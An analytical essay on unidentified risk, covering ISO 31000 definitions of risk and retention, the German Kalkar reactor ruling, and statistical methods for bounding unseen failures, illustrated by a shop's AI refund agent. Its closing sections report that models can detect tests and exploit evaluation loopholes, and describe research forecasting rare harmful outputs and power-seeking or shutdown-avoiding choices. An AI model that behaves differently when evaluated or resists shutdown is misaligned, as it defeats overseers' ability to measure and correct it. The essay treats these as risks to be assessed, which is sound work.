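Three accidents is a small sample. If the true rate had been one in 20,000, the chance of three or more in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 4%, so bad luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. Two of the accidents happened outside the United States, to reactors the study wasn't about. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk. The record is decent evidence that early assessments left out something important, but "four times" is a rough figure.

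### Is a risk that nobody has described a risk at all?

Some definitions of risk make it doubtful that a risk can exist before anyone describes it, as we have assumed so far. In a well-known definition from 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick describe risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Many analysts understand a probability as somebody's degree of belief. Nobody has a degree of belief about a scenario that nobody has considered, so it has no probability and isn't in the set. On this view, "unidentified risk" is a contradiction, and the shop's risk before anyone discovered the thefts really was $150,000.

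The sociologist Eugene Rosa took the opposite view. He defined risk as a situation or event in which something people value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. On this definition, risk is a state of the world, so the thefts are a risk whatever the shop's staff believe. In *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, Aven and Renn (2009) object that a state of the world can't be high or low, so people who define risk this way can't compare two options by their risk. They prefer to define risk as the severity of an activity's consequences together with the uncertainty about them.

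Their definition excludes unidentified risks if uncertainty has to be somebody's conscious doubt. Aven's *On how to conceptualise and describe risk* deals with this by separating risk from descriptions of risk. He sorts eleven definitions and classes those based on an analyst's degrees of belief as descriptions. He points out that drivers face risk whether or not anyone has worked out a probability. A description also depends on background knowledge, which can be wrong. For example, an analyst may give a low probability of deaths on an oil platform because he assumes that the structure will survive a certain load, but it may fail under a smaller one.

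This distinction answers most of the objection. The shop's register describes its risk but leaves out the thefts, which are also part of that risk. ISO's wording also helps, because a deficiency of information doesn't require conscious doubt. The shop lacks information about the thieves whether or not anyone there feels unsure.

Someone who thinks all probability is belief can still recognize unidentified risk. The shop's staff can believe that their list is probably incomplete, even though they can't have a degree of belief about account thefts they have never imagined. Everett and Dezfuli account for this in their models by adding an item called "unknown failure causes" beside the known ones. Analysts give this item a probability based on experience with similar systems, without specifying the causes.

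Aven (2011) argues in *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology* that many key definitions in ISO's 2009 vocabulary are inconsistent or lack a clear meaning, including those of risk, hazard, risk identification and risk description. Elsewhere, he asks whether risk really is the *effect* of uncertainty, and whether there is no risk where nobody has defined any objectives. The second question matters for unidentified risk because, if the shop has no objective about treating couriers fairly, even a more thorough search for risks to its objectives won't find the harm to a courier whom the agent wrongly blames. ISO's link between objectives and other people's needs is only a partial answer, because the shop still has to recognise the courier as an interested party.

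The standard also had supporters. The paper *ISO 31000:2009* (2010) presents the standard and its vocabulary as a first step towards resolving inconsistencies between existing definitions, after four years of work, seven drafts and input from hundreds of risk professionals. It accepts that the new terms are difficult for people used to different ones, and treats compromise and change as inevitable in standardisation. Aven's criticism hasn't changed ISO's definition of risk. The 2022 vocabulary has no entry for "risk description", although a clear definition would have helped readers distinguish a register from a risk.

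Aven's distinction also affects how to read the shop's $450,000. Unidentified risk exists whether or not anyone calculates it, but any figure for it depends on a calculation. The thefts' expected cost of $100,000 a year is an average over many imagined similar years, which Aven would call a model. That model is close enough to reality for a shop with thousands of refunds a year, but for a new kind of system with no comparable history, it may be unclear which similar cases to average over. Such a system's unidentified risk can be just as real, but nobody could look up a figure for its "actual risk", even with hindsight.

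## What does "retained risk" mean, and can an unknown risk be accepted?

Suppose the shop's managers sign a statement accepting the refund agent's residual risk. Their register puts that risk at $150,000 a year, but the actual figure is $450,000. ISO's vocabulary makes it hard to tell whether they have accepted the other $300,000, because its entries on retention, acceptance and residual risk conflict.

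### The conflict in ISO's vocabulary

ISO defines risk retention as accepting the potential gain or loss from "a particular risk". It defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". Together with the entry on residual risk, these lead to an impossible result:

1. Residual risk can contain unidentified risk.
2. Retention includes the acceptance of residual risks.
3. Acceptance is an informed decision to take a particular risk.
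4. So an organisation that retains its residual risk may have made an informed decision to take a particular risk that it hasn't identified.

Nobody can make such a decision. To decide about the account thefts, the managers would have to tell them apart from other risks, and for the decision to be informed, they would have to know something about the thefts.

Two details of ISO's wording may weaken the derivation. ISO usually puts an entry number after a term it uses in its defined sense, and "acceptance" has no number in the entry on retention, so it may just mean putting up with something. The note there also refers to residual "risks" in the plural, which suggests what is left of each listed risk. But ISO also gives "retained risk" as another name for residual risk, including the unidentified part, so the thefts are a retained risk even though nobody retained them in the sense of ISO's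 entry on retention.

The verb "retain" is ambiguous in the same way in ordinary English. Someone can retain an old coat because she decided to keep it or because she forgot it was in the attic. The thefts are retained in the second sense.

### How the wording changed after 2007

The conflict was more obvious in the committee draft from ISO (2007). Its note on retention included the acceptance of "risks that have not been identified as well as residual risks", although the draft already defined acceptance as an informed decision. The words "as well as" also separated unidentified risks from residual risks, while another note in the draft allowed residual risk to include unidentified risks.

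The last treatment on the draft's list was retaining the risk "either by choice or by default". An organisation that retains a risk by default hasn't decided to keep it, so this wording applied to the thefts.

Both phrases are missing from the published text. The 2009 entry on retention, which IADC's *Risk Retention* reproduces, mentions only residual risks.

| Entry | 2007 draft | Current vocabulary |
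|---|---|---|
| Risk retention | Includes accepting unidentified risks "as well as residual risks" | Includes accepting residual risks |
| Risk treatment | Can mean retaining a risk "by choice or by default" | Can mean retaining a risk "by informed decision" |
| Risk tolerance | The organisation's readiness to "accept" a residual risk | The organisation's or an interested party's readiness to "bear" it |
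| Risk avoidance | A "decision" to stay out of an activity or leave it | An "informed decision" to do so |
| Risk acceptance | An "informed decision to take a particular risk" | The same |

ISO gives no reason for these vocabulary changes, but most of them tie retention and acceptance more closely to deliberate decisions. "Bear" is a better word than "accept" for unidentified risk, because the shop bears the cost of the thefts whether or not anyone there knows about them.

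The revision also left ISO without a term for keeping a risk by default. The managers haven't avoided, reduced or shared the risk of theft, or decided to keep it, so none of ISO's treatments describes what happened.

### Residual risk that nobody has reduced

Suppose the shop's staff had also listed rounding errors in foreign currencies, which cost $10,000 a year, and the managers had decided that fixing them would cost more than it saved. That decision counts as treatment, so the full $10,000 a year would remain as residual risk. A company could treat every risk in its register this way without reducing any of them.

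ISO adds that a risk can be accepted "without risk treatment", which is hard to reconcile with its list of treatments, since that list includes keeping a risk by informed decision. In practice, a reader who wants to know whether a company has reduced a risk needs the figure from before treatment as well as the residual one.

### Active and passive retention

Insurance specialists call it active retention when a company knows about a risk and plans to pay for the losses itself. They call it passive retention when the company ends up paying because it overlooked the risk or wrongly believed that a policy covered it.

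The *risk retention* entry in IRMI's insurance glossary covers only active retention. It defines the term as the "planned acceptance of losses" through deductibles, deliberate decisions not to insure, and "loss-sensitive plans", in which the price of insurance depends on the customer's own losses.

For example, the shop might insure against prompt injection with a deductible of $25,000 a year and decide not to insure overpayments. It then actively retains the first $25,000 of each year's losses from prompt injection and the full cost of overpayments. Suppose the policy also excludes fraud through customers' accounts, and the managers never noticed because they never thought of such fraud. If thieves take $100,000 that way, the shop pays for that too, but it retained this risk passively.

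These losses can look the same in the accounts afterwards, but beforehand the managers could compare the deductible with the price of fuller cover and set money aside for it. They could do neither for the thefts. "Retained risk" is a reasonable name for everything that remains only if it includes passive retention, which ISO removed from its entry when it dropped the words about unidentified risks.

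### Who bears the loss?

In insurance, a company that retains a loss pays for it, but residual risk can fall on other people. If a thief has already collected a customer's refund, the customer may struggle to get her money when she returns the goods. A courier whom the agent wrongly blames for a missing parcel loses work. Calling these risks "retained" would be misleading, because the shop keeps the savings from using the agent while others bear part of the loss.

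The shop hasn't shared these risks either. ISO defines risk sharing as an "agreed distribution" of risk, and neither the customer nor the courier agreed to such a distribution.

ISO also doesn't require the person who makes the informed decision to be the person who would suffer the harm. A company can therefore accept a risk to somebody else and still follow the definition. The entry on risk tolerance covers interested parties' readiness to bear a residual risk, but a vocabulary can't require a company to ask them whether they are ready. The problem is most serious when the harm could be large and the people exposed cannot easily avoid the risk, as with a nuclear power station.

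### The Kalkar decision

A German case shows how a court can justify making the public bear a risk that nobody can fully describe. On 18 December 1972, the authorities issued a first construction permit for a fast breeder at Kalkar, a type of reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. A higher administrative court thought that the dangers of plutonium required parliament to set more concrete rules, and it referred the question to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the constitutional court upheld the existing law.

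That law allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of current science and technology. Ernst Benda, then the Court's president, explained the reasoning in a lecture printed in *Technische Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981). The state has a duty to protect life and health, even when harm is only remotely likely. But it doesn't have to guarantee absolute safety, because such a rule would ignore the limits of human knowledge and prevent the state from licensing almost any technology.

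The Court still required the state to demand whatever precautions are necessary according to the latest science, and to refuse the licence if engineers cannot yet build them. The state may grant a licence only if harm is "practically excluded", and the worse the possible harm, the lower its probability must be. Uncertainty beyond this threshold of "practical reason" is due to the limits of human knowledge, and everyone has to bear it as a "socially adequate" burden.

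The Court held that the farmer had to bear this remaining risk, without claiming that he had accepted it. The decision to use nuclear power belonged to parliament and concerned an activity, not any particular accident. The Court added that parliament didn't need to declare in the law that it accepted the risks. Parliament bore political responsibility for the consequences, and the constitution might oblige it to reconsider if unexpected developments undermined the original decision.

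Every technology may have unknown risks, so a ban on unknown risk would be a ban on technology. This is a strong argument against demanding certainty. It shows that a state has to allow some unknown risk, but not that people have to bear the unknown risk of a breeder reactor, since there are other ways to make electricity.

The Court's test is also hard to apply to unknown risk, because experts can judge that an accident is practically excluded only if they have thought of it.

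Benda himself thought that "practical reason" couldn't provide a sure boundary, because drawing it involves a value judgement. He found it especially unclear whether cost could play a part. Some lawyers proposed that the state should prevent dangers at any cost, but require precautions against more remote risks only where they were technically feasible and affordable. Benda considered this at least constitutionally defensible. But if cost counts, part of the remaining risk comes from a limited budget rather than limited knowledge, and the Court's justification doesn't apply to that part.

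Lawrence (1989), in *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung*, describes the remaining risks of nuclear power as extremely unlikely or unknown, but real. He objects that calling them "socially adequate" depends on a value judgement that still needs a legal basis, since the constitution protects people's bodily integrity and allows only certain limits on that right. His description covers both known but very unlikely accidents and unknown ones. If engineers choose not to protect against one of the known accidents, a neighbour can challenge that choice in court, but an unknown accident involves no specific choice to challenge.

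Lawrence also reports the criticism that authorities and courts examined each plant separately and so missed the growth of the total risk. Nuclear power's share of German electricity rose from about 9% in 1975 to 36% at the end of 1985, when there were 19 plants. If every plant met the same licensing standard and had a one-in-100,000 chance of a severe accident per year, the chance of at least one such accident across 19 plants would be about one in 5,300 per year, and it would rise with each new plant.

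A further difficulty is that future generations will have to live with the radioactive waste. Benda cites the legal scholar Hasso Hofmann, who argued that the state may not endanger their rights more than it may endanger those of people alive today. Parliament's political responsibility is little help to them, since they can't vote in time to change the decision.

### Accepting a limited total

Managers who can't make a decision about the account thefts can still decide whether to accept losses up to a certain amount. ISO defines risk appetite as an "amount and type of risk", and uses the term "risk aggregation" for combining several risks into one. Suppose the shop pays all the agent's refunds from a separate bank account with no overdraft, and never puts more than $2 million a year into it. The agent then can't wrongly pay out more than $2 million, whatever the cause. If the managers know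 this and can afford the loss, they have made an informed decision about the total without knowing every risk that contributes to it.

Insurers do much the same when they sell "all risks" property policies, which cover damage from any cause the contract doesn't exclude, up to a stated sum.

The limit covers only losses that pass through the account, so it excludes the shop's $50,000 of lost profit from impatient customers and the courier's lost work. A target is weaker still. If the managers decided to accept a total risk of up to $400,000 a year, they would compare it with the $150,000 in the register and think they had $250,000 to spare when they were already $50,000 over.

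Aviation also has a standard for outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US regulator, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. They find that frontier AI developers tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, often without an explicit rule for judging the total risk. Such a rule would be hard to write because the harms include financial losses, physical injuries and violations of privacy, which have no common unit.

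The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment, later changes and mitigations that fail. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave this margin out. Someone also has to decide how large the margin should be. If the shop doubled its register's total to be safe, the new total would be $300,000, still $150,000 too low.

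Another established approach is to accept a new risk if the organisation has reduced other risks by at least as much. The shop might argue that its agent replaced employees who made more expensive mistakes. This comparison is fair only if both totals include unidentified risks, and people have had much less time to discover the agent's faults than the employees'.

The amount of money in an account does not limit the harm a reactor or a powerful AI system can cause. Any limit on total risk would have to apply to the probability of severe harm, and whoever set it would need evidence that the system stayed below it.

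### Accepting for a limited time

ISO makes accepted risks subject to monitoring and review, so acceptance doesn't have to be permanent. The shop could authorise its agent for a three-month trial and state in advance what would end it early. If the unlisted risks cost $300,000 a year, the expected loss during the trial would be $75,000, and the managers might find the thefts in the accounts before losing more. They would be accepting all the risks of those three months, including risks they hadn't identified.

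The Kalkar judges relied partly on a similar idea. Because the reactor was a prototype, they didn't require parliament to have examined all possible consequences of breeder technology yet. A decision about large-scale use would come in the 1990s at the earliest.

A trial works best for losses that are frequent and reversible. A disaster with a one-in-100 chance of happening each year has about a one-in-400 chance in three months. The trial would almost certainly end without it, and the managers would learn very little about that risk. If the disaster did happen, it would be too late to prevent the loss by stopping the trial.

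It can also be difficult to stop an activity once people have invested in it. Lawrence describes this as a general problem of long-term planning, in which changing course becomes less likely as the investment grows. Germany did change course after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when parliament passed a law speeding up the phase-out of nuclear power. The Bundesverfassungsgericht found most of that law constitutional in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016).

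A society can withdraw its acceptance of a risk without any new technical finding. In a judgment quoted in Energy Transition's *German constitutional court* (2016), the court reasoned that the assessment of a high-risk technology depends heavily on politics and public acceptance, and can therefore give weight to events that change public awareness "without bringing to light new dangers". This answers the objection that the accident in Japan didn't make German reactors any less safe.

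But the Court also criticised the fixed closing dates, because they gave two utilities, RWE and Vattenfall, too little time to produce the electricity agreed in 2002. An organisation that accepts a risk provisionally can reduce such disputes by announcing the end date and the grounds for stopping before anyone invests expecting the activity to continue.

### Consent from the people exposed

Asking the people who bear the loss for their consent would give them a say, which a spending limit or a deadline doesn't. People can consent to unknown risks in a general way, as drug trial volunteers do when they agree to take a drug that may have unforeseeable effects. This isn't acceptance of a particular risk in ISO's sense, but the volunteers know that there may be unknown risks, and they can leave the trial.

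The shop could ask its customers for similar consent. It would have to tell them that an AI agent handles refunds and may fail in ways nobody has foreseen, and let them choose a human employee instead. A sentence in the terms and conditions wouldn't be enough, because few customers would read it and those who did would have no alternative.

Couriers are harder to include, since they don't choose how customers claim their refunds. The farmer at Kalkar had made his refusal clear by suing. If every neighbour's consent were necessary, one person could stop any power station.

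In place of consent, the law relies on a decision by parliament and a fair procedure for the people affected. Benda describes a later decision on the Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear plant, in which the Court held that the state shares responsibility for the potential dangers of a plant it licenses. An authority can violate people's basic rights if it ignores procedural rules that exist to protect them. Neighbours therefore have some right to take part in the procedure, but no veto. This is a reasonable substitute for consent when an accountable public authority makes the decision. A company that releases a product has no comparable authority to decide which unknown risks other people should bear.

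## Can testing and counting put a limit on unidentified risk?

Evidence that a system stays below a limit on the probability of severe harm has to cover causes that nobody has listed. Testing can supply some of that evidence. If the shop tries its refund agent on thousands of requests, any failure counts, even if nobody at the workshop thought of its cause. If no test fails, a simple calculation shows how much that result proves. Two other methods use the pattern of what people have already found to estimate what they have yet to find.

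### What a clean run of tests proves

Before the launch, the shop runs the agent on 10,000 refund requests. The shop counts any payment over $1,000 that it didn't owe as a failure, and finds none. The probability of failure per request, p, could still be above zero, because a rare failure might easily not appear in 10,000 requests. But p can't be very large, or finding no failures would be surprisingly lucky.

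If every request has the same p, and the requests are independent of each other, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly draw the line at results with a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, so if p were higher than 3/n, a run this clean would happen less than one time in 20.

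Surgeons have the same problem when they report that a new operation has no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that they use the 3/n rule for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular injury may still have a true injury rate of up to 3%.

For the agent, 3/10,000 is 0.0003 per request, which allows up to 300 large wrongful payments in a million requests. To show that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the shop would need about three million clean requests. For 99% confidence, the rule becomes 4.6/n, so the shop would need 4.6 million.

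The derivation doesn't depend on what causes a failure, so the bound covers account thieves, double compensation and anything else missing from the register, as long as the tests give each cause a fair chance to show up. That condition is difficult to meet. If the shop's staff write the test requests, none will come from a thief who has broken into somebody else's account, and the bound won't cover those thefts. The tests must also be independent. If staff produced the 10,000 requests by rewording 100 originals, the evidence may be worth little more than 100 trials, for which the bound is 3%.

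The bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can mislead when used in later calculations, and says it is "better to be candid than conservative". For example, the shop may be choosing between its agent, with 10,000 clean requests, and a rival product with 1,000. Neither product has failed, but if the managers treat the bounds as estimates, the rival looks ten times as dangerous.

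Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a 1997 result about what to do after a test fails and the fault is fixed. It is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count at zero. With one failure in n trials, the 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

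### Ultra-reliable software

In 1993, two pairs of researchers asked whether testing could ever show that software was reliable enough to fly an aircraft. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

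In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of the system would take about ten billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years, to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

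Software developers hoped to do better by extrapolating. They remove each bug as it appears, track the falling failure rate, and use a "reliability growth model" to predict the rate after further fixes. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

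Testing finds the frequent faults first. The remaining faults show up rarely, so each takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A program can have many unidentified faults of this kind, and testers will almost never encounter one.

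Littlewood and Strigini also looked at what somebody should believe after a clean run. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a "prior" belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who begins with no information, the chance that the system survives another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. The observer would need to see a billion clean hours before the chance of another billion reached 50%.

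A good track record provides only limited assurance. If a developer's method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that chance is 90%, which is far too low for an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini also considered formal proofs, backup programs and combinations of evidence, and concluded that no method available at the time could validate ultra-high reliability in complex software.

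They returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found the basic message still valid. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, although many people had assumed they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run at ten inputs a second, needs about 16 months. Faster computers had made long test runs cheaper by 2011, so other doubts became more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the procedure for checking outputs judges them correctly.

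### Adding what experts already believe

If testing alone is too slow, the remaining option is to combine it with an expert's prior belief about the system. The result may then depend mostly on that belief. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) helped to develop in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, limits this danger by requiring the expert to specify very little.

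*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an expert who says "I am 90% confident" that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Infinitely many detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method searches for the one that leads to the worst conclusion after the tests.

For the refund agent, the worst starting belief puts 90% of its weight on a failure probability of exactly 0.001 and the other 10% on about 0.011. The

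 second value is high enough to raise the expected failure probability, but low enough that the agent would still have a fair chance of passing 100 tests. After 100 clean requests, the expected failure probability is about 0.0014. An observer who started by treating every failure probability as equally likely would be at about 0.01 after the same 100 requests, and would need more than 700 clean requests to reach 0.0014.

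So the expert's statement provides as much evidence as about 600 tests, if it is justified. That condition is a serious one for unidentified risk, because the expert's confidence is based on the ways of failing that the expert has thought of, and an unlisted cause such as the account thefts would make that confidence misplaced.

Without strong evidence for the prior, a cautious assessor needs much more testing. Salako and Muhammad consider the claim that a program will handle its next 46 demands with a probability of about 99%. If the assessor treats all failure probabilities as equally likely beforehand, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. A conservative assessor, who takes from that prior only how likely the failure probability is to be below one in a million, above one in 10,000, or in between, needs 46,861. With one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320, and under some stated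 beliefs no amount of failure-free operation afterward is enough. Salako and Muhammad add that small departures from independence can change such results significantly, and that showing ultra-high reliability is often still infeasible.

### Estimating how many incidents will be of a new type

Once the agent is at work, the shop can use its incidents to estimate the chance that the next one will have a cause it has never seen. The shop logs 200 incidents, sorts them by cause, and finds that twelve causes have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is 12/200, or 6%. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

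To see why it works, imagine that any one of the 200 incidents had arrived last. Its cause would have been new to the shop only if no other incident shared it, which is true of 12 of the 200. The chance that incident 201 has a new cause should therefore be about 12 in 200, or 6%.

The algebra agrees. If cause i accounts for a share pᵢ of all incidents, then:

- the chance that the next incident is new is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n over all causes;
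- the expected share of one-off causes among n incidents is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).

The two sums differ by at most 1/n. Nobody needs to know the pᵢ, or how many causes there are.

This method estimates the unknown from the shop's own log alone, but with 200 incidents the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n). For 200 incidents and 95% confidence, that is 36 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 42%. Reducing the guaranteed error to five points would take about 10,000 incidents. The guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of causes, and the usual error is much smaller, but a manager shouldn't treat the 6% as precise.

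The estimate also depends on how staff sort the incidents. If they file account thefts under "false claims", the thefts never appear as a new cause. If they describe every incident so finely that no two match, the estimate is 100%. The estimate measures how often new causes will turn up, but not how much they will cost. The same 6% could be the chance of a new but harmless $20 mistake or of a new $20 million mistake that would close the shop.

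Software testers use the same estimate before anything has gone wrong. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to crash it. *STADS* (2018) counts paths through the program's code the way an ecologist counts species, and estimates the chance that the next input will take a path no earlier input took. Even if the tool has found no crashes, a high chance of new paths means much of the program is still unexplored.

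Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to AI. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) defines the goal of testing as covering the way people will use a system after release, whereas ordinary software testing usually aims to cover all inputs evenly. The paper derives an upper bound on the probability of meeting a failure type that testers haven't seen, and the bound stays valid whenever they decide to stop. Ordinary bounds don't have this property, because a team that checks its figure every evening and stops at the first good one will tend to stop when the figure is low by chance. The paper's bound also covers all unseen types together, which matters because 100 unseen types with a probability of 0.1% each add up to 10%.

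*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate from situations a system has never encountered to those it has encountered fewer than a minimum number of times. If the shop's agent has handled two gift-card refunds, they are no longer new to it, but two cases are little evidence that it handles them well. The minimum can also help engineers decide when a system should decline to answer.

### Estimating how many hazards two teams missed

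Capture–recapture needs no incidents, so the shop could use it on the day of the workshop. Biologists invented it to count animals. They catch some fish, tag and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have tags.

The shop sends two teams to look for hazards separately. The first finds 20 and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 hazards, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 15 hazards are half, there are 30 in all:

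N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different hazards, which suggests that they missed five.

With numbers this small, the estimate is unstable. An overlap of 12 would have given an estimate of 25 hazards, with two missed. An overlap of 8 would have given 37 or 38, with 10 or 11 missed.

A larger problem is that the method assumes every hazard is equally easy to find, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states. Suppose the agent really has 60 hazards, of which 20 are obvious and 40 are obscure. Each team has an 80% chance of spotting any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of spotting any obscure one. On average, each finds 16 obvious hazards and 4 obscure ones. About 13 appear on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives about 30 hazards in total, of which the teams have found 27. The managers would think three or four hazards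 were missing when the real number is about 33.

Keeping the teams apart doesn't solve the problem, since the two teams in this example never spoke to each other. The problem is worse when teams have the same training and read the same incident reports, because they then tend to overlook the same things. If both ask the same chatbot for ideas, their lists may overlap almost completely, and the formula will imply that they have found nearly everything even if they haven't.

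John Knight and Nancy Leveson demonstrated this effect in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. Programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that people make similar mistakes and that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input suggests that another is more likely to fail on it too.

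The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one team examines the software and the other the warehouse, because they will find few hazards in common. An overestimate is at least the more cautious error. When the teams have similar backgrounds, it is sensible to treat the estimate of five missed hazards as a minimum. The estimate also excludes hazards that neither team could have found.

### AI systems and the fair-sample assumption

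Testing and Good–Turing both need a sample that resembles what comes later, which is hard to arrange for AI systems.

The system may change. A clean run of 10,000 requests is evidence about one version of the agent, with one set of instructions and tools. When the supplier updates the underlying model, strictly speaking the count goes back to zero, and three million clean requests are a lot to repeat every few months. Uses change as well. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, how people prompt it, and the tools and other systems connected to it. The pre-launch tests contained no gift cards, so they can't put a limit on losses from gift-card fraud.

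Adversaries don't send random requests. A prompt injection that worked in one message out of a million would have only a 1% chance of turning up in 10,000 randomly chosen messages. But a fraudster who discovers it can send it every day and sell it to others, so it would no longer be rare. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore applies the Good–Turing estimate only to attackers with resources similar to or smaller than the tester's. This limit matters for AI developers because their models may face millions of users with plenty of time.

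Testers may also fail to recognise a harm. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for them. If testers notice only a fraction d of failures, the 3/n rule limits d × p to 3/n, so the bound on p is 3/(n × d). If the shop's testers notice one failure in ten, their 10,000 clean requests count as only 1,000, and the bound is 0.003 instead of 0.0003. For harms they never notice, such as the courier losing work because the agent blamed him, d is zero and there is no bound. More testing won't provide one until somebody decides to count that harm as a failure.

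The newest difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In statistical terms, the testers are then sampling from the wrong population. More tests give them a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves in real use.

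How much evidence is lost depends on how many tests the model detects. If it detects nine in ten and behaves well in all of those, only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean results are evidence about real use. The bound is again 0.003, provided the undetected tests are otherwise representative. If the model detects every test, a clean record is compatible with any failure rate in real use. Testers rarely know what proportion the model detects, so they can't correct for it with confidence. Capture–recapture is less affected because it relies on people's lists of hazards, but a team that builds its list by watching the model in tests has the same problem.

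### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

The 3/n rule treats every clean result alike, although some are much closer to failure than others. A language model's answers are usually partly random, so one request that it refuses today may have a one-in-1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, while another has a one-in-a-billion chance.

Jones, Tong and colleagues used this extra information in work at Anthropic, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. They measured it either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model was to produce a particular text. Then they converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), took the ten highest-scoring queries in a small test set and fitted a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the number of queries.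 They extended the line to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set would be to produce the behaviour. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events, gives reasons to expect such a line.

In their main experiment, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, and in 72% of cases across all settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

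The method also estimates the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment, which can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. For example, if each of 500,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned actions, such as a model choosing to gain power or avoid being shut down. They gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions. They used test sets in which the model never favoured the bad option to forecast how often it would do so in the larger set. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about ten, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

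An estimate within a factor of ten is useful when there is no other, and it may be good enough for a developer who needs to know whether a behaviour will appear once a year or once an hour. But the experiments were narrower than real deployment. The largest covered hundreds of thousands of queries, while real models answer billions a day. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model does when it acts freely.

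Even with better data, the forecasts would have a further limit, because the researchers had to choose a behaviour before they could measure it. Chlorine gas and power-seeking were already identified risks, whose probability was too low to see in a small test. The forecasts can show that such a risk is underappreciated, but they can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

### What each method can bound

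The methods reach different parts of the remaining risk.

| Method | What it can limit or estimate | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free testing | How often failures occur from all causes together, listed or not | Causes absent from the tests, and harms that testers don't notice |
| Good–Turing | The share of future incidents that will have an unseen cause | How much those incidents will cost, and causes that appear only after conditions change |
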